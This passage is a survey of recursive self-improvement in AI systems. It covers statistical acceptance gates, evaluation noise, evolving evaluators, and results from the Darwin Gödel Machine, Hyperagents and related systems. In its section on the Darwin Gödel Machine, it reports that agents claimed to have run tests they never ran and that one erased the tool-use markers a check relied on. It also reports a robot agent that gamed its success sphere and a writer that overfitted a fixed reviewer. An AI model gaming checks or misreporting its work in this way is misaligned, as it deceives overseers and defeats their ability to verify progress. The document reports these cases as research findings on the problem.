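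A guarantee about one update does not keep a series of updates on course. Moser and colleagues show this with programs that solve a set of tasks, such as the six in the table below. A program's timed score is the number of tasks it solves within the time limit, and its true score is the total number it solves. Every update makes the program faster at one task and makes it fail at another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Timed score | True score |
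|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the timed score accepts all three updates, although each lowers the true score. The gate can't distinguish a slow correct answer from a wrong one, so this happens without self-reference or any attempt to deceive it. A time limit therefore prevents the self-referential contradiction but not this kind of drift.

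Moser and colleagues recommend a short time limit for routine decisions and an occasional check with a longer one. If the longer limit allows enough time for the slow answers, the original version solves six tasks and the latest only three. The check requires a saved copy of an earlier version, because the latest version has no slow answers left and scores three under either limit. A longer limit can still miss even slower answers. It is an open question how quickly drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of checks.

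### Gates that rely on small samples

These worst-case results show that every gate misjudges some program, but not how often a real proposer would produce such a program. Moser and colleagues stress that their theorems neither show that any particular system is broken nor rule out self-improvement. Ordinary systems run for a limited time and try a limited number of changes, so the contradiction need not arise. A more pressing problem is the gap between the measured score and real quality, which is often due to chance.

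A check that tests candidates on a small sample favours lucky ones. Suppose a model writes four new versions of an instruction, and each leads to the right answer 50 per cent of the time. On 16 questions, each version's score has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so the highest of the four scores averages about 63 per cent. With 256 questions, the highest would average about 53 per cent.

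*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the loop kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the loops' final scores were on average 13 to 20 points higher than the instructions' accuracy on the unused questions, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

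Some of the apparent progress was due to chance. In one test, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good and used 16 questions. Its measured score rose by 12.5 points on one classification task and 14.1 on another, but its accuracy on unused questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. These are averages over only four runs, but four more runs also showed large overstatements.

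A separate check can correct the average error. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions, using a tenth of the resources that the loop's own evaluations took. This removed the average overstatement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. As in the example with six tasks, the check compares an old version with a new one on a measurement that the gate does not use.

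### The price of a stricter gate

Another approach is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limits the probability that the system will ever accept a change that is not an improvement. *PACE* (2026) describes a gate that limits the probability of error for each decision separately. With a limit of 5 per cent per decision, 100 worthless proposals could lead to five false acceptances on average. A limit of 5 per cent for the whole run would require much stronger evidence for each change, because 100 decisions sharing it equally would be allowed only 0.05 per cent each.

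*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a compromise called TRUST, which limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that do serious harm. Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other gates in agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows. Each agent had 30 rounds to improve at answering questions about texts or at programming. The table gives averages over six combinations of model and task, with five runs of each. The greedy gate accepts any change that raises the measured score.

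| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Improvements that the gate accepted | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 3% | 14% | 24.8 |
| Whole-run limit, first version | 0% | 1% | 2.8 |
| Whole-run limit, second version | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The trade-off between soundness and completeness appears here in ordinary systems, without self-referential candidates. The two gates with a whole-run limit both use the method of Wu and colleagues, but with different statistical tests. Neither gate made a mistake, but the first accepted only three changes across all its runs and the second accepted none, so the agents stayed almost unchanged.

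The greedy gate gained almost as much as TRUST, although nearly half of the changes it accepted were not improvements. Many of those changes must have done little harm, or later changes must have made up for it. TRUST's final gain was higher in four of the six combinations, and Hu and Tang found that none of the rules they tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. There is stronger evidence that strict gates prevent losses than that they speed up progress. The largest fall in an agent's true score during a run averaged 5 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 points with TRUST.

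TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it allows up to 30 per cent of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. It also depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same questions distorts the scores.

Over a very long run, a strict limit on harm can block nearly all progress. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe from features that overlap between the two groups. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves, one standard deviation apart. A threshold that lets through one in a million unsafe changes also lets through only about 87 in a million safe ones. This matches the limit Scrivens reports for a million rounds with one expected mistake. Like a proof-based gate, a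 verifier can avoid this trade-off by accepting only changes with a mathematical guarantee of safety. It could accept about 500,000 safe changes in the same comparison.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators

A fixed test also loses its value once every candidate passes it. The researcher Alex Iacob calls such a test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past" in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators as well as its agents. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

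The design uses the fact that an evaluator can be easier to test than the work it judges. No benchmark can score a newly written scientific paper, but researchers can test an automated reviewer on papers that people have already accepted or rejected. These papers serve as an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers.

1. The system keeps an archive of program versions. Each version contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge their work, and a further agent that edits the code of all of them, including its own. The search repeatedly tests a version or creates an edited copy of one.
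2. The search consists of periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and judges all the agents' work.
3. Meanwhile, the search also edits evaluators and tests the new ones on the anchor.
4. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the current evaluator stays.
5. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps other results, such as whether a program passed its tests, and can have the new evaluator judge saved work again.

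The anchor score is a cautious estimate of an evaluator's accuracy that accounts for how many cases it has judged. There is an estimated 95 per cent probability that the evaluator's true accuracy is higher than this score. For example, an evaluator that gets 85 of 100 cases right would beat one that gets 9 of 10 right, because the first scores about 78 per cent and the second about 64 per cent.

Erasing old scores prevents the system from mixing scores from lenient and strict evaluators. Because the epochs double in length, repeating every erased evaluation would add at most twice the total number of evaluations. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends a further check for such systems. If a score changes, developers can have the old and new evaluators score the same saved version to see how much of the change comes from the evaluator.

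### Did changing the evaluators help?

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. The table shows the best agent from each search. DeepSWE and Polyglot are programming tests, while panels of automated judges assessed the papers and proofs.

| Test | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
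| Polyglot, tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Papers, average acceptance rate | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers |
| Proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems |

The programming results are encouraging but weak evidence. The difference is 23 tasks against 21 on DeepSWE and 119 against 116 on Polyglot. Each row compares only one search of each kind, so luck could account for some of the difference. Both DeepSWE agents used the model GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. With a simple standard program around it, the same model solved 69 per cent of the tasks at that setting and 83 per cent at the high setting, so the evolved program made up for much of the difference in reasoning effort.

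It is also unclear how much the evolving code reviewer contributed to the DeepSWE result. The search used seven reviewers after its initial one. The first six were of little use as judges, because they accepted between 82 and 100 per cent of the programs from the search that failed their tests. The last accepted 21 per cent of the failing programs, but it also accepted only 35 per cent of those that passed. The winning agent had appeared long before this reviewer took over. Iacob and colleagues suggest that work on the reviewer may have improved the programmer directly, since 83 per cent of the accepted code changes in this search affected parts that the two shared.

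The gain in paper writing is much larger, and it does not depend on extra search. With about as much search as the fixed system used, the Red Queen writer already had an acceptance rate of 38.8 per cent. One of the four judges came from the Red Queen search, but without that judge the acceptance rates are still 42 per cent for Red Queen and 26 per cent for the fixed system. No human expert read the papers, and the judges disagreed widely. One accepted 86 per cent of the best writer's papers, and another accepted 5 per cent.

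A smaller experiment on papers shows why a fixed evaluator can be a problem. When the reviewer never changed, the writer learned to satisfy it so well that the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the final check and could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. This reviewer judged only 78 per cent of the anchor papers correctly, compared with 91 to 95 per cent for reviewers from searches that could replace the reviewer.

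The system can also correct a reviewer that is too lenient towards AI-written papers. The fixed system's best reviewer accepted such papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. When the Red Queen search replaced a reviewer, the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted became examples for later reviewers to reject. This produced a reviewer that accepted about 30 per cent of each kind, but its accuracy on human-written papers was 80 per cent, compared with the lenient reviewer's 88 per cent. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The method also treats every AI-written paper that a replaced reviewer accepted as bad, although some may have deserved acceptance.

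The best Red Queen agent's advantage over a hand-built system at writing proofs depends on which judges are counted. With all three judges, the agent scored 4.33 and the hand-built system 4.07, but one judge had evolved in the same search as the agent. Without that judge, the agent scored 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. The agent also wrote fewer proofs that earned full marks. It still beat the agent from the search with fixed evaluators, which scored 3.60 with the same two judges.

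### What the anchor can and cannot correct

The theorem about sound and complete gates still applies when a system replaces its evaluators, because each evaluator is an automatic gate while in use, and so is the procedure that chooses its successor. The anchor gives that procedure external feedback. If the system measured every evaluator exactly on an anchor of N equally important cases, each new evaluator would have to get at least one more case right than the last, so there could be at most N replacements. If each estimate could be off by up to 2 percentage points, a new evaluator could be up to 4 points worse than the old one.

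Other designs with changing evaluators also keep something fixed outside the loop. *VeriEvolve* (2026) mentions agents that change their own benchmark of mathematical problems but still check the proofs with the same program. An anchor made of human judgements is less reliable than a proof checker. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to the distinctions it contains. If the people who accepted or rejected the anchor papers regularly missed some kind of error, a reviewer that caught it would score no higher on the anchor, and could even be replaced by one that missed it too.

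## What have systems that rewrite themselves achieved?

The Red Queen Gödel Machine belongs to a family of systems that edit their own code and test the results. These systems have clearly raised their scores on tasks a computer can mark, though they often started very low. There is much less evidence that they become better at improving themselves. The best evidence comes from Hyperagents, where an editing procedure developed on two tasks also worked on a third. In nearly all published systems, people still set the goals and check the results.

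### Networks that change their own weights

In ordinary training, a separate procedure adjusts a network's weights. In 1993, Schmidhuber described a network that adjusts its own weights while it runs. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the network receives its errors or rewards as inputs and learns how to change its weights in response. Training therefore also improves how the network learns.

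Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a modern version in 2022. The network stores its weights in a table of numbers, W. For each input, W produces an answer, two lists of numbers, k and q, and a learning rate, β. Apart from some steps that keep the numbers within bounds, the network then updates W as follows.

1. It applies W to k, which gives W's present response to k.
2. It applies W to q, which gives the response that k should produce instead.
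3. It changes W to W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ, where kᵀ is k written as a row.

If k has length 1, then kᵀk = 1, so the new response to k is Wk + β(Wq − Wk). With β = 0.5, the response moves halfway to its target, for example from 2 to 4 if the target is 6. W itself determines what changes, in which direction and how fast. This is closer to strict self-reference than a looped transformer is, because the network reads part of its own contents, though only one response at a time.

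The update formula stays fixed, and ordinary training on many example sequences sets the starting weights. The changes the weights then make to themselves last only until the end of a sequence. Irie and colleagues tested the design on recognising new kinds of image from a few examples and on simple video games. The results showed that self-modifying weights can learn, but did not show that they can improve without limit.

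SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes lasting changes to a language model. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. An ordinary training procedure then uses this material to update the model's weights. The researchers test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again, and reward the model for writing material that leads to better answers.

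After two rounds of this, the model answered 47.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passages alone. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent. The reward still came from questions with known answers, and the researchers kept the training procedure and the number of rounds fixed. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

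A system that keeps changing itself needs a way to undo bad changes. Ren and colleagues trace one method, the success-story algorithm, to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s. At each check, the learner compares its average reward over its whole life with its average since each change still in force. Suppose it has earned 1.0 per minute over its whole life, 1.4 since its first change and 1.2 since its second. The average since the second change is lower than the average since the first, so the learner undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 1.4 is higher than the lifetime average of 1.0. The method requires no proof that a change helps and no separate test set, but a change can survive just because the environment became easier.

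### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Programs that rewrite their own rules are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO changed the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces this judgement with automatic tests. It also drops the original Gödel machine's demand for a proof. Each agent is a program built around a language model whose weights never change. The search begins with one simple agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

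1. **Parent selection.** The software picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnosis.** A language model reads the parent's code, a record of its work on a task, and the results of tests that the agent could not see. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a programming request.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
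4. **Test.** The new agent attempts a few tasks. In one of the two sets of experiments, it has to solve more than four of ten to receive the other 50. Tasks that it never receives count as failures.
5. **Archive.** The software keeps the new agent if it still runs, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the exact selection rule for the DGM's successor, which is similar. Let m be the average score of the three best agents. An agent with score s and c working children gets the weight

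1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1/(1 + c)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. For an archive of three agents, with m = 0.4, this gives:

| Score | Children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 16% |
| 40% | 0 | 55% |
| 30% | 0 | 29% |

The best agent is the least likely to be chosen here, because the search has already tried four changes to it. This keeps the search from focusing only on one early success.

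An agent can change its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works, but not the language model, the tests, the selection rule or the diagnosis step. The run ends after a preset number of rounds, 80 in the main experiments.

### What it gained, and what it cost

On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks tested, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. Researchers have since judged this benchmark flawed, so the scores are hard to interpret. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the tasks used in the search for better agents. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of the gain on the search tasks therefore carried over to the full benchmark, though part of it was specific to those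 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the DGM. In one, the first agent made all the edits, and the best SWE-bench score was 39 per cent. In the other, the search kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, and the best score was 23 per cent. The archive therefore mattered more than having improved agents do the editing.

A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so it is expensive to repeat runs to find out how much of a result is luck.

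The DGM also gamed a measure. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had never run. The researchers tried to fix this with a score based on markers that the software printed whenever an agent used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check had nothing to detect.

A faulty measure of success can have the same effect. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics loop that counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a sphere around its target. The agent learned to stop on the sphere's surface. The agent's changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the intended task in 123 rounds.

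### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that programs well isn't necessarily good at designing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore chooses which agents to use as parents by the combined record of each agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solved 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 12 of 60. The family's rate is 22 out of 80, or 27.5 per cent. Agent B solved only 8 of 20, but its descendants solved 36 of 60, so its family's rate is 44 out of 80, or 55 per cent. A search that ranks agents only by their own scores would favour A, whereas HGM favours B. HGM can still select agents with short records, because their rates are uncertain. As in the DGM, the language model and the tests stay fixed, and the search ends when its budget runs out.

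On 60 tasks from SWE-bench, HGM's best agent scored 56.7 per cent and the DGM's 53.3 per cent. That is a difference of two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. HGM also used less than half as much processor time as the DGM, which is more impressive.

Good scores in such a search don't always carry over to other tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a later system that Chen and colleagues cite, raised its score on the 60 Polyglot tasks used in its search from 51 to 93 per cent. Its agent gained only 10 and 13 points on two other programming tests. An agent from an HGM search run for comparison lost 3.4 points on one of those tests.

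### Hyperagents: changing the procedure that makes the changes

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible when the tasks are programming tasks, because editing its own code is also programming. But an agent that gets better at writing poems does not get better at editing its code as a result.

Hyperagents remove this assumption by dividing the program into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with one instruction, which is to modify any part of the code. It can add memory, tools or new ways of choosing what to change. In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the selection rule and the number of rounds stay fixed.

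On Polyglot, Hyperagents did about as well as the DGM; its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The other experiments went beyond programming. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it wrote reward functions, formulas that determine what a simulated four-legged robot learns. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median scores over five runs of 100 rounds each, on tasks that the search had not used.

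| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes all edits | 0 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Existing hand-built solution | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 exaggerates the improvement. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, while correctly formatted guesses would be right about half the time. Much of the early progress therefore came from learning to format answers correctly.

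The complete system did significantly better than both reduced versions and the original DGM. But each system was run only five times, so the evidence can't be very strong. Even if two systems were equally good, one or the other would do better in all five comparisons about 6 per cent of the time. The complete system did not differ significantly from the DGM adapted by hand, so it found, without human help, an editing procedure about as good as one that people had written for each task.

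Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often wrote ones that only made it stand tall.

### Did editing the procedure make the difference?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better editors in general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze the editing procedure and gave each meta agent 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. They also moved the two parts separately. The table shows how much the test score rose.

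| Moved from the earlier tasks | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements. Meta agents from the adapted DGM gained nothing when they moved to the new task.

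The improved meta agents had given themselves memory and a record of results. According to one stored note, version 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, and version 64 was better balanced. According to another, version 66 had become worse and accepted 94 per cent of the papers. Later versions could then correct the mistake.

However, the comparison used a weak baseline. The first meta agent had only its one-line instruction, and in most runs it did not even fix the answer format in 50 rounds. The experiment shows that the improved procedure beats a very simple one, but it does not show that improvement speeds up.

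A longer experiment makes acceleration look less likely. After 200 rounds in which the editing procedure could change again, the system reached 0.64 when it started with the transferred agents and 0.61 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not significant. Starting with the transferred agents saved time but brought no clear lasting advantage, although scores may also be harder to raise near the top. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

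### Other tests of a better improver

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim that the procedure for making improvements got better. Only four of those 26 compare an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

The starting point matters because a system and its editing procedure usually change together. Suppose the early procedure gains 0.1 on a system that is hard to improve, and the later one gains 0.8 on a system that is easy to improve. The later procedure seems far better, but the two might do equally well on the same system, and more runs of the same kind would not show whether they do.

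The few direct comparisons give mixed results:

- In MetaRSI, the updated procedure raised a system's score by 7.2 points and the original one by 4.9.
- In STOP, a 2024 system that improves the program it uses to improve other programs, the later procedure helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.
- In AIDE², a procedure found by automatic search and one designed by people finished at 0.780 and 0.782, in either order, after three runs each. The developers call the result inconclusive.

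Chen and colleagues did not count the Hyperagents transfer test because, in the version they examined, both agents were transferred together. The experiment that transfers only the meta agent avoids this problem.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) adds another level. One language model with fixed weights plays text-based games, rewrites the program that surrounds it, and rewrites its strategy for making those changes. The code that carries out this last step stays fixed, so the levels can't continue indefinitely. The games supply the scores, and the search ends after a set number of rounds.

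The model made 15 to 39 points more progress in four games of moderate difficulty. It did no better in NetHack, which was too hard for it. A better surrounding program can't replace abilities the model lacks, and a game the model almost always loses gives little information about which changes help. The gains are for the whole system, so they don't show how much rewriting the strategy helped.

### Do the gains keep coming?

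If each round's gain is r times the previous one and r is below 1, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r), where g is the first gain. With g = 10 points and r = 0.5, the total never exceeds 20 points. The total grows without limit only if r is 1 or more.

Chen and colleagues report that ECG-RSI, a system that trains models to interpret heart recordings, improved less with each round. It gained 13.1 points on outside tests in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Meanwhile, its error rate on the data that guided its changes fell from 40 to 21 per cent, which suggested much more progress than the outside tests did. On three of the seven outside tests, it became worse in the last round.

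A system that continues for too long can also undo its earlier gains. In tests of agents that search for better training data, 78 per cent of the searches that continued past their best result ended with a worse one. A system that keeps its best version avoids this loss, but it has to identify that version using tasks that did not guide the search.

Repeated runs would show how reliable such gains are, but few studies include them. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies repeated the whole process at least once and checked the results on a separate measure. An AI assistant did most of the sorting for this count, and the figure was 14 per cent in a smaller random sample that people checked.

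### How many loops run without people?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal guides the changes, while people check the results and decide what to use. In the third, which the paper calls a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its changes without human review.

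Nearly all the papers belong to the second group, and closed loops are rare in every area they cover. This is a rough picture, because the sample favours recent work and companies don't publish everything they do. The labels can also hide a good deal of human work. In the robotics loop described above, people made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every change the system accepted.

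Self-improvement loops are common where work is easy to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of surveyed self-improvement systems check their work against something a machine can verify. The paper argues that the availability of such checks determines which fields get these loops more than the models' ability in each field does, but it presents this as a position rather than a finding.

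The closest published example of a closed loop in AI development is A-Evolve-Training. For several weeks, it ran the later stages of training for a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and methods, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no person involved. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

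During the run, the system's internal score reached record highs while its score on the external leaderboard did not improve. The system detected this mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign, which it could do only because it had feedback from the leaderboard. But because that feedback also guided the search, the system's final leaderboard position is less convincing as a test result. People had chosen the goal and the range of permitted changes, and the developers don't claim that the system achieved recursive self-improvement.

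### AI that helps to build AI

Some AI systems already improve the tools used to develop AI, without rewriting themselves. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. According to the survey of 1,250 papers, AlphaEvolve's discoveries include faster code for multiplying matrices, better scheduling of work in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. These gains can make the next model cheaper to train, but each improves a particular component with a measurable goal.

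Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. This figure doesn't measure research progress. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on programming and 60 on planning, running experiments and interpreting results. Even if programming took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so it would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic also says that choosing which problems to work on remains a bottleneck.

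Tests of research judgement support this. In one benchmark in the survey, models assess 1,099 research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had already rated. All 12 models tested were too optimistic, so they would be unreliable for initial decisions about which projects deserve resources.

Models can also produce research that looks better than it is. In another experiment, programming agents carried out whole research projects. An automatic reviewer given only the papers scored the best agent's work about the same as average human submissions to a major conference. Reviews that also covered the code and data, and reviews by people, were less favourable. A loop that relied on reviews of the paper alone could reward convincing papers instead of good research.

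Whether faster AI research could sustain itself also depends on computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2014 to 2024 to study whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can, AI researchers might speed up progress without many new chips; otherwise, extra researchers would mostly wait for experiments to run.

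The two models of the data give opposite answers on whether labour can replace computing power. The basic one suggests that it can. The other accounts for frontier experiments needing ever larger training runs, and it suggests that labour and computing power have to grow together. The data end in 2024, so they provide little evidence about what happens when AI systems do much of the research.
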